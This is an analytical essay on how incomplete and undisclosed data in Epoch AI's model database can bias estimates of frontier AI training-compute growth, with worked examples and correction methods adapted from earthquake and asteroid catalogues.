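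The second method compares each model with others published around the same time. Sevilla and colleagues used it in 2022 to define their large-scale group. They called a model large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for all models published within two years of it. If log compute is normally distributed, about 22% of models meet this threshold.

Since 2024, Epoch AI has preferred to define frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. These models stay in the data after larger ones overtake them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to 276 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and 45 qualified.

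### The objection to the 2022 group

When Sevilla and colleagues presented their study on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called StellaAthena objected that the researchers seemed to have relabelled a handful of the most expensive models from each year. StellaAthena asked why the large-scale group left out big language models such as Turing-NLG, GShard and Switch, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to very different conclusions.

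Jaime Sevilla replied that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". He stood by the distinction but listed 13 models that could reasonably go on either side of the line. The paper confirms that the choice came before the rule. Its researchers first marked the large-scale models by looking at the plot, and then set a threshold that reproduced their choice. (Sevilla's reply gives the threshold as 0.72, the paper as 0.76.)

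Sevilla and colleagues later added a test of other thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 and raised its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This addresses the concern about borderline cases but not the concern about the sample, because every threshold was applied to the same papers. The test also doesn't show that the large models form a separate group, since a threshold would divide a single continuous spread of models too.

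### How each method reacts to a missing model

| Method | Small model missing | Large model missing | Random gaps that shrink over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | No effect | A record is lost, and smaller models become false records | Growth looks too fast |
| Far above average (2022) | Threshold too high | A model is lost, and the threshold is too low | Little effect on average |
| Running top ten (2024) | No effect | A model is lost, and a smaller one can take its place | Growth looks too fast |

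A small model can never set a record, so leaving it out doesn't change the list of record-setters. But one missing or mistaken record can affect the list for years. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, had such high compute figures in the 2022 data that few later models exceeded them. Removing both increases the number of record-setters between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, because models that had ranked below them then count as setting records.

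The 2022 method selects only large models, but missing small models still affect its threshold. Suppose log compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and the database is missing the lower half of models. The average rises and the spread shrinks, and the net effect is a threshold about 0.5 OOM too high. Only the top 10% of all models then pass instead of the top 22%, which raises the average compute of the selected group by 0.4 OOM. If the small models are missing in year 0 but present by year 10, estimated growth of the large-scale group is about 0.04 OOM a year too low, half the error that the same gap causes in a trend fitted to all models. A missing large model lowers the threshold instead, by nearly 0.2 OOM if the model is 2 OOM above the average in a comparison of 20 models.

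The running top ten depends only on whether the database contains the frontier models. Cottier and colleagues preferred it for that reason, noting that methods based on quantiles or on distance from a trend depend on data about models outside the frontier.

If a frontier model is missing, the list loses one point, and the model that would have ranked eleventh can qualify. The entry threshold stays too low until ten models larger than the missing one have appeared. This distorts the estimate less than a missing record-setting model does, because nine other models still keep the threshold high.

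### Why random gaps matter at the top

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the largest and smallest of several draws from a normal distribution. It is 3.08 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.02 for 100. The distribution is symmetric, so the largest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws and 2.51 for 100.

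Suppose developers release 1,000 models every year, and log compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM. In year 0 the database records a random 1% of them, and in year 10 a random 10%. The largest recorded model is on average 1.54 OOM above the mean of all models in year 0, and 2.51 OOM above it in year 10. Better coverage therefore adds 0.97 OOM over the decade, or about 0.1 OOM a year, to a trend fitted to each year's largest recorded model. If true growth were 0.6 OOM a year (4x), the trend would show 0.7 (5x). A trend fitted to all recorded models would still show 0.6 on average.

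The running top ten has the same problem, because quite ordinary models can enter it early in a sparse record. If the list starts empty, the first ten models qualify whatever their size. Even if it starts with older models, compute grows fast enough that most new entries soon outrank them. A rough calculation can assume true growth of 0.6 OOM a year and, again, a spread of 1 OOM. If the database records ten models a year at random, more than 60% of them enter the top ten on release, and they average only 0.6 OOM above the mean for their date. If it records 100 a year, about 12% enter, and they average 1.6 OOM above the mean. Going from 10 to 100 recorded models a year over a decade therefore again adds about 0.1 OOM a year to the growth estimate.

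An early list can be unselective. In the 2022 data, seven of the roughly 20 models from 2009 to 2016 set a training-compute record, compared with seven of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022. Epoch AI's 2024 study included many more early models, so its top ten should have been more selective.

These calculations are simplified, because real log compute doesn't exactly follow a normal distribution, and budgets and chip supply limit how far the largest model can be above the rest. The error would be smaller with a shorter upper tail and larger with a wider spread. Models are also unlikely to be missing at random, since developers and journalists publicise the most expensive ones. If a database always records the largest models, random gaps among the others don't affect a top-ten trend.

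An increase in the number of models released is different from an increase in coverage, the share of those models that the database includes. If developers release ten times as many models, the largest will tend to be larger, and a complete database would show this real growth. Only the growth that comes from increased coverage is an error.

### The 2024 estimates

Epoch AI estimated that the compute of top-ten models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. This is faster than the 4.1x it found for all notable models over the same period.

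The older definition gives a very different result for the same database and period, putting growth among large-scale models at 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x), slower than among notable models in general. Cottier and colleagues found a similar difference in their study of training costs, where selecting models by their distance from the overall trend gave slower growth than the other methods. A threshold based on that distance rises only as fast as the average for all models. If the largest models grow faster than the average, few early models pass the threshold, and those that do are far larger than other models of their time.

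Epoch AI also tested whether the choice of ten mattered. For every list size from five to 20, estimated growth since 2010 was between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. Cottier and colleagues reported that their estimate of growth in training costs was similarly stable with lists of three, five and 20.

This stability shows that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary cutoff, but it is weak evidence about coverage. Every list comes from the same database, so a model that the database lacks is absent from all of them. The lists also overlap, since every model in the top five is in the top 20. In the simplified case above, coverage rises from ten models a year to 100, and the true growth rate is 4.0x a year. A top-five list gives about 5.0x and a top-20 list about 5.1x, so the two estimates agree closely even though both are too high.

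If coverage of the largest models had risen tenfold over the whole period of Epoch AI's fit, with a spread of 1 OOM, that rise would account for about 0.07 OOM a year of the measured growth. True growth would then be about 4.5x a year instead of 5.3x. The tenfold rise is hypothetical, so this only shows how large the effect could be.

Epoch AI also fitted trends to the top models of three companies. It estimated that training compute grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI from 2017 onward, 4.9x at Google DeepMind from 2012 and 7.1x at Meta from 2015. These figures are a useful comparison because a company's main releases are easier to list than a whole field's, but the intervals are wide, with OpenAI's running from 2.5x to 10.2x. When Epoch AI used only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, the estimate roughly doubled to 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

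### The slowdown around 2018

A single rate of 5.3x a year doesn't describe the top-ten data well. Up to June 2020, just after the release of GPT-3, frontier compute grew 6.9x a year (5.9x to 8.0x). Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed, and dated the change to about January 2018, with a plausible range from late 2016 to August 2019.

The estimated growth rate after the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Epoch AI left both out of its preferred estimate because of the compute they used for simulated games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards, because their compute figures are high. The estimate also depends on whether the fitted line can jump at the break or only change slope. The table gives annual growth after the break, with 90% intervals.

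| Shape of the fit | AlphaGo Master and Zero excluded | Both included |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changes, no jump | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Slope changes, jump allowed | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

Epoch AI's text cites the two figures in the top row. Without the AlphaGo programs, the fits with and without a jump are about equally good. With them, the fit with a jump is better, so 4.4x is better supported than the 3.3x that Epoch AI highlights. Since Epoch AI has revised AlphaGo Zero's compute sharply downward, including it in a new fit should matter much less.

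Lohn had already found a slowdown in late 2023, using Epoch AI's data and the looser record rule. A line with a bend fitted better than a straight one by 32 points on a statistical score that penalises extra parameters. Lohn treats a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. Epoch AI considers this rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, since one extreme model raises the threshold for all later ones. Lohn's result confirms that the bend appears in the recorded data under this rule too, but it can't show whether missing models helped to produce it, because both analyses rely on the same database.

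Epoch AI's explanation is that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could increase compute quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, training required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account.

Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for slow growth among large-scale models. Splitting a model across many chips requires specialised engineering teams, and training had become expensive enough to strain budgets. One estimate put the cost of Google's T5 language model project at $10 million. They also mentioned the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, but it came too late to have started a slowdown in 2018.

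Sparse early coverage could also contribute to the apparent slowdown. This is an inference from how top-ten lists work, and Epoch AI does not propose it. If the share of large models included in the database rose until 2018 and then held steady, estimated growth would be too fast before 2018 and about right afterwards, so the trend would appear to slow even if true growth were constant. Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough since 2018, the year of the estimated break.

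The effect could account for roughly half the difference between growth of 6.9x and 4.2x a year. Those rates are 0.84 and 0.62 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a difference of 0.22. If the spread is 1 OOM, a tenfold rise in coverage between 2010 and 2018 would add about 0.12 OOM a year to the estimate of earlier growth.

But there is no direct evidence that coverage of *large* models rose so much. The small language models of 2016 to 2018 that Epoch AI added later can't change a top-ten list, and the most expensive systems of the 2010s were conspicuous at the time. Better coverage is therefore more likely to explain part of the slowdown than all of it. A search for missing high-compute models from 2010 to 2015 would help settle the question. If it found many, the early trend would start higher and the slowdown would shrink.

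A list of models from a new field can exaggerate long-run growth even when no models are missing. Epoch AI fitted a separate top-ten trend to language models released since June 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. With a single growth rate for the whole period, the fit gives about 10x a year. If the rate is allowed to change once, it falls to 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) after mid-2020. Epoch AI attributes the faster early growth to language models starting with little compute and catching up with the largest models in other fields. That growth was real, but forecasters who extrapolated it would have expected far too much compute.

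### Checks on the recent trend

A later analysis by Epoch AI avoids the sparse early years by starting in 2018. It estimates that the training compute of top-ten models grew 4.17x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.74x to 4.62x. The estimate stayed about the same with lists of five, ten and 15 models, and with starting years from 2017 to 2019. Varying the starting year is the more useful test, because an estimate distorted by an incomplete early list should fall as the start moves later. But because the earliest start tested was 2017, the test can't show how much the years before then distorted the longer trend.

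In the same analysis, missing data changed a frontier growth rate. Epoch AI split compute growth into chip speed, number of chips and training time, and fitted each trend to the models for which it had that figure. The three factors grew 1.41x, 1.69x and 1.53x a year, which multiply to only about 3.6x. When Epoch AI used just the models for which it knew all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate. Epoch AI attributes the lower result to differences in the missing data for each factor. Such gaps are common even for famous models. For a separate study of how long frontier language models take to train, Epoch AI had only 38 models released since 2020 with a known duration.

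Epoch AI's latest figure is 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, which agrees with the 5.0x it found in 2024 for top language models after mid-2020. The latest figure doesn't show that growth has sped up since the 4.2x estimate, because the two cover different fields, periods and list sizes, and their intervals overlap.

Comparing individual record holders does not require a list of models. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and calculated how much compute the largest model of December 2023 would have used at different growth rates. Growth of 4x a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5x gives 8 × 10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the actual record holder, took about 5 × 10^25. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record rose tenfold in 19 months, or about 4.3x a year.

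One undisclosed model could change that rate. If a model with no published compute estimate had held the record in July 2025, with twice Grok 4's compute, growth since Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have been about 6.6x a year.

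## Undisclosed compute and late entries in recent years

Many of the largest recent models are well known but have no public compute figure. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell. If the models without figures used more compute than the others, leaving them out makes recent growth look too slow. Missing small models have the opposite effect.

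### How many models lack a figure

In counts made since 2024, between a third and a half of the models had no compute figure. By October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), the list of confirmed models had grown to 127 and the unconfirmed list to 94. The table below also includes two counts that Epoch AI made in May 2025. The most recent count, from May 2026, is unofficial and comes from *Historical Baseline* (2026), a report that an automated pipeline produced from Epoch AI's public data.

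| Models | Counted in | With a figure | Without | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known or suspected to exceed 10^23 FLOP | April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 51% |
| Known or suspected to exceed 10^23 FLOP | October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 43% |
| Notable, probably above 10^23 FLOP | May 2025 | 84 | 72 | 46% |
| Notable base models released in 2023 | May 2025 | 44 | 26 | 37% |
| All notable models since 1950 | May 2026 | 521 | 490 | 48% |

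These rows cover different populations, so they don't form a trend.

Epoch AI hasn't published a count that would confirm the 521 in the last row. Its guide to the database also uses the number 521, but for models that may exceed 10^23 FLOP, so the match is a coincidence. Epoch AI's latest fit offers a partial check. It included 428 notable models released between 2010 and September 2025, which leaves a plausible 93 for the decades before 2010 and the months after September 2025.

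The share of models without a compute figure is probably higher among the newest ones. Epoch AI's latest fit includes only 56 models from June 2024 onward. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, uses Epoch AI's data and shows 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. At that rate, developers released about 130 notable models between June 2024 and September 2025, so more than half of them have no compute figure. For 2026, *Historical Baseline* found only two notable models with a compute figure by 2 May.

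Epoch AI found that the number of notable models with a compute figure had grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for notable base models, so the share with a figure rose over the long run. But the kind of model that lacks a figure seems to have changed. Many old papers omitted hardware details, whereas some of the companies that now withhold them train the world's largest models.

The share of frontier models without a compute figure is hard to define, because a model normally needs a figure before anyone can rank it in the top ten. In the data behind *Historical Baseline*, 10 of the 123 models that Epoch AI had marked as frontier had no figure. The true share must be higher, since most large models of unknown compute are never marked as frontier. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP is a better guide, and eight of its 33 models (24%) had no figure.

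### Which developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. The three companies account for up to 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, reports that the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

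Other developers still publish enough for a good estimate. Epoch AI calculated the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B from their parameter counts and training data, and classes both estimates as high-precision. Stanford HAI shows training-data sizes for 2025 models from Alibaba, the Chinese company Zhipu and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Disclosure also varies by field. Rahman and colleagues noted that proprietary systems such as Runway's video generator Gen-2 typically come without details of data or hardware.

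The companies that disclose the least are among the biggest spenders. Stanford HAI warns that its recent comparison of American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated", because American developers haven't reported their training compute. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it says more confidently that training compute can be estimated independently and has continued to rise, but this is true only of models about which outsiders have enough information.

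Missing compute estimates have already made it look as if the record for training compute did not rise in 2024. Kumar and Manning report that in early 2025, the largest 2024 model in Epoch AI's notable set was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, used more, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Rahman and colleagues had already named two models from early 2024, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, as probably among the largest ever trained, and had no compute estimate for either.

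Kumar and Manning's forecast relies on an uncertain figure for the largest training run of 2024, which they fixed at GPT-4o's compute. Their median estimate for that year was 31 models within one order of magnitude of the largest. For each of the next four years, when the largest run could vary, the median was only 14 to 16. If an undisclosed model from 2024 used far more compute than GPT-4o, fewer models were within that range in 2024 than they estimated.

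### How Epoch AI fills in missing figures

When a developer doesn't report training compute or fully describe its model, Epoch AI has to estimate the compute from hardware, benchmark scores, cost or a combination of these. If the developer doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI may infer them from the institution and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used the current generation of its own processors. For Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's prices. For Mistral Large 2, it combined benchmark scores, details of the earlier model and information about the training cluster.

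Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for errors of up to a factor of 3, 10 or about 30, depending on how much staff had to assume. If they know the hardware and training time but must guess the utilization, the estimate is usually within a factor of 3. MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the factor-of-10 class. Its developers reported a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format, which Epoch AI says could change the result fourfold. The factor-of-30 class covers estimates based on leaks, partial hardware reports or test scores, as well as cases in which a developer says only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

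Compute estimates based on test scores are the most likely to be wrong in the same direction for many recent models. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Denain also found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones. If better training methods add 6 points to a new model's score, an analyst who reads its compute off a curve fitted to older models will overestimate it by a factor of about 3.

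The error could be larger for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these training methods give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute (the compute used in the long first stage, when a model learns from a large body of text). A curve fitted only to earlier models would therefore overestimate a reasoning model's compute by up to a factor of ten and make recent growth look too fast. To avoid such overestimates, Epoch AI compared the leading language models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This works if a developer of equally efficient models has published its compute.

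### A worked estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of training than about the number of operations. It estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

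Those ranges are enough to estimate training compute from the hardware. An H100 performs at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the common 16-bit number format, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that rate. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
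| Training compute, FLOP | 9 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |

All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently, and the utilization range also runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the 90% interval is about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or a factor of 2.2 in either direction. This is narrow for a model whose developer disclosed almost nothing, but it assumes the 16-bit format. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed and, at the same utilization, doubles the estimate to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, which suggests that GPT-4.5's compute is in the upper half of the interval.

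How much this error matters depends on how an analyst uses the figure. GPT-4.5 came out nearly 15 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Even if Gemini's figure is exactly right, growth between the two is 3.8x a year with the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.0x with the lower end of its interval and 7.1x with the upper end. So comparing these two models can't show whether growth slowed sharply or accelerated sharply.

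The same error has little effect on a line fitted to many models. *Historical Baseline* used a top-ten rule that compares each model with others from the preceding year, and found growth of 5.97x a year among the 113 models that qualified from 2018 onward. If the release dates are evenly spread, raising GPT-4.5's compute tenfold would increase that estimate to only about 6.03x.

Errors that many models share are more serious. Suppose the estimates for every model from the last two years of that fit are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, which could happen if most came from test scores. True growth would then be about 5.2x a year if the estimates are too high and 6.9x if too low.

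### Models that enter the database late

Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but it may not add less prominent ones until a periodic literature review, and small ones may not count as notable until years later.

In May 2025, the number of notable models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's database appeared to have fallen slightly since 2021. A copy of the database from a year earlier showed a similar fall, but starting in an earlier year. A real decline should start in the same year in both copies, whereas a delay in adding models would lower the counts for the most recent years in each copy. Epoch AI concluded that the fall was mostly due to incomplete coverage, including the lack of published training details, but that part of it could be real.

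The same caution applies to the AI Index. Stanford HAI reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but its data are from 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the year ended. The chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35. Stanford doesn't explain the difference, but late additions could account for it.

The mix of developers also suggests that more small models will be added to the database. In the February copy, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. University models usually take less compute and rely more on citations to qualify as notable, so some of those published in 2025 will probably qualify later. It is impossible to say how many, because the low university count may also reflect companies' rising share over the previous decade.

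Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their April 2025 forecast. The database runs a few months behind releases, so they judged that year's data still incomplete. They fitted the forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. However, an analyst who drops the latest year can't detect a change that began in it.

### Two gaps with opposite effects

Small models that enter the database late and large models with undisclosed compute can have offsetting effects on estimated growth. Suppose log compute is normally distributed with a spread of 2 OOM, about the spread among Epoch AI's notable models, and its average grows by 0.60 OOM a year for ten years. The data for the first eight years are complete. In the last two years, half of the models with below-average compute have not entered the database yet, or the 10% of models with the most compute have no compute figure, or both.

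| Missing from the last two years | Error in the recent average | Fitted growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4.0x |
| Half of the below-average models | 0.53 OOM too high | 4.4x |
| The top tenth | 0.39 OOM too low | 3.7x |
| Both | 0.07 OOM too high | 4.0x |

The estimate is almost exactly right while both gaps exist. As staff add the late models, they close only the first gap, and the estimate falls from 4.0x to 3.7x. An analyst who compared the two fits might report a slowdown, even though developers had done nothing differently and the database had become more complete.

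The two gaps don't cancel in a trend fitted to the ten largest models, because the small models entered late would never have been among the ten. The absence of large models with undisclosed compute lowers the recent end of the trend, and nothing in the data offsets this. When large companies stop publishing, such a trend is therefore affected more than one fitted to all models.

The earliest data for 2026 show how hard it is to tell the gaps apart. *Historical Baseline* found that the year's results were far below its trend line and attributed this to incomplete data rather than a slowdown, which is sensible given that there were only two models. It also says that later data may raise the estimated growth rate slightly, because reporting has tended to favor high-compute systems. That reasoning seems backwards if it means that large models are reported first, because the models added later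 would then be small and would lower a trend fitted to all models. The prediction could still be right if the two models are low because developers have disclosed compute only for their smaller systems, and estimates for the larger ones follow.

### GPT-5 and the possibility of a real slowdown

A flat stretch in the data can also mean that developers really did use less compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. OpenAI published no figure for either model, so this too is an estimate. Epoch AI was uncertain about the exact numbers but considered the ranking very likely.

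Epoch AI's explanation starts with post-training, in which developers improve a pre-trained model's behavior and problem-solving. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with older methods gives about the same performance as spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods.

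According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have required more experiments, more specialised data and more time, while competitors were pressing it to release something. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports a related reason from Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

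If this account is right, publishing every figure would not remove the dip between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But how dramatic the dip looks depends partly on the models' names. Each whole-numbered GPT model had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a GPT-5. It used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4, by the hardware estimate above. If OpenAI had named it GPT-5, the series would have shown slower growth and no fall.

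Compute growth can also slow among the best-performing models without slowing among the largest. Epoch AI says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or growth of at most about 1.6x a year. At the 5x a year that Epoch AI estimates for the largest models, compute would have grown 56-fold over the same period. Both rates can be correct because the models with the most compute weren't always the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals. The lower rate is less certain than it looks, though, because one of Epoch AI's two examples is OpenAI's o3, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives no compute figure for it.

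Training compute counts only a model's final training run, so it can fall while a developer's total compute use rises. Despite GPT-5's smaller training run, Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending that the company's budget for research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This budget covers experiments as well as final training runs, and according to Epoch AI, most of it went to experiments and other research in 2024.

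The boundary of the final training run is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI notes that a large model may generate training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller one's. The same question arose for AlphaGo Zero, which trained on simulated games. If developers increasingly rely on generated data and analysts leave out the compute used to generate it, they will underestimate compute growth even if developers fully disclose their compute.

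Grok 4 set the record for training compute in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run a year or more later. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, doesn't explain why no model has a higher published estimate. If the record had grown 5x a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either no developer trained a model that large, or at least one did and nobody outside the company has been able to estimate its compute.

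Spending on compute doesn't show whether a larger training run took place. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so at least one developer probably had the means for a larger run. But OpenAI's spending also rose in the year it released GPT-5.

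## Ways to measure and correct for missing models

Seismologists, astronomers and epidemiologists also work with records that miss small or obscure cases, and miss more of them in some years than in others. Some of their methods estimate how much is missing, while others restrict the analysis to the part of the record that is nearly complete. Most need information that is hard to get for AI models, such as a known distribution of sizes or a second, independently compiled list.

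### Completeness thresholds

Instruments miss many small earthquakes, so an earthquake catalogue is complete only above a certain magnitude. Seismologists estimate this magnitude of completeness from the Gutenberg–Richter law, which Mirwald, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *SeismoStats*, write as

N(m) = 10^(a − b(m − m_c))

where N(m) is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, and m_c is the magnitude of completeness. The value of a reflects the total number of earthquakes, and b measures how quickly they become rarer as magnitude rises. Worldwide, b is about 1, so there are about ten times as many earthquakes for each unit decrease in magnitude. On a logarithmic scale the counts form a straight line. At low magnitudes they fall short of it, and the Alaska Earthquake Center's *What is magnitude of completeness?* takes the point where they leave the line as the threshold.

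Mirwald and colleagues' software automates three versions of this idea. The first sets the cutoff at the magnitude with the most recorded earthquakes, plus a safety margin of 0.2. The second raises the cutoff until the estimate of b stops changing. The third finds the lowest cutoff above which the magnitudes are close enough to the exponential distribution that the law predicts.

Coverage changes over time, so each period needs its own completeness threshold. Michael (2014), in *How complete is the ISC-GEM Global Earthquake Catalog?*, divided the shallow earthquakes in a global catalogue into seven periods. The threshold fell from magnitude 7.7 in 1900–1917 to 5.7 in 2004–2009. An analysis that covers several periods has to use the highest of their thresholds, which is 7.0 for 1918–2009. Michael tried four estimation methods, which disagreed, and chose the final values by judgement.

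These thresholds are all higher than the catalogue's own entry limits. Storchak, one of its compilers, says that for lack of time and resources they generally included only earthquakes of at least magnitude 7.5 until 1918, 6.25 until 1959 and 5.5 after that. By Michael's estimates, the catalogue was incomplete just above each limit. Likewise, Epoch AI's use of a 10^23 FLOP threshold for large-scale models doesn't mean it has found nearly all the models just above 10^23.

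To use this method for AI, an analyst would need to know, for each period, the training compute above which the database records nearly every model in the chosen population. Seismologists' techniques can't supply this threshold, because seismologists detect missing earthquakes by comparing their records with a known distribution. If log compute is roughly normal, models far below the average really are rarer than models near it. A threshold set at the most common value plus a margin would fall just above the average and exclude more than half the models, even if the database were complete.

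An older technique, Stepp's method, does not depend on the distribution of magnitudes. According to the documentation for OpenQuake, a software package for earthquake hazards, the analyst compares the observed rate of earthquakes with the rate expected from a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a steady average rate. Developers release AI models in growing numbers, so an analyst who applied the method to them would mistake growth of the field for improving coverage.

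Even a correct threshold can bias a growth estimate, because a compute trend follows the average and a cutoff changes the average. By contrast, discarding small earthquakes doesn't affect b, because an exponential distribution has the same shape above any cutoff. A fixed cutoff at 10^23 FLOP can halve estimated growth, as in the earlier example, because only unusually large models pass it in the early years. A cutoff that fell over time, like Michael's, would also exclude a larger share of early models than of later ones.

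Truncated regression can correct for a known cutoff by estimating the whole distribution from the part above the cutoff. In the earlier example, the method recovers the true growth rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year if the analyst assumes the correct spread of 1 OOM. If the analyst assumes a spread of 1.5 OOM, the estimate rises to about 1.0 OOM a year, or tenfold annual growth. The correct spread is hard to estimate from the data because the early models above the cutoff come only from the upper tail.

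A cutoff set at a fixed fraction of the largest model's compute at the time avoids most of this bias, provided that the distribution keeps its shape. The analyst would find the lowest fraction at which coverage is still good in the worst-covered period, and use it for every period. This leaves little data, since according to Epoch AI the median year since 2010 had only three notable models with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. In practice the method becomes much like a top-ten trend.

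### Counting late discoveries

Astronomers estimate completeness separately for each size of asteroid. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, report that surveys had found 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre by around 2010. They simulated a full population of asteroids, worked out which ones past surveys would have detected, and estimated that only about 38% of those larger than 140 metres had been found as of 2023.

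Astronomers found 897 near-Earth asteroids in 2011 and 3,189 in 2022, but discoveries in the brightest class, roughly those larger than 1 kilometre, fell from 19 to 4. That number fell because few large asteroids were left to find, not because astronomers searched less, since they found many more small ones.

Someone with dated copies of Epoch AI's database could do the same for models. For each release year, they would count how many models in each compute class first appeared in each later copy. The years need separate counts because the population of models keeps growing. If staff were still adding small models from 2020 but had added no large ones for years, coverage of the large ones would probably be nearly complete. The counts would also have to leave out old entries that became notable only because Epoch AI changed its criteria. The test can't detect models that no search could find,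 such as secret ones.

Astronomers have also used re-detections of known asteroids to estimate how complete their search is, according to *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016). If half the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue, and the survey is equally likely to detect known and unknown ones, the catalogue is about half complete.

### Comparing independent lists

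Capture-recapture applies the same logic to any two lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one list has 80 models, another has 60, and 48 are on both. The first list contains 48 of the second list's 60 models, or 80%. If the second list is a fair sample of all models, the first contains 80% of them too, and the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general,

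estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both

The two lists together name 92 different models, so the method estimates that eight are on neither.

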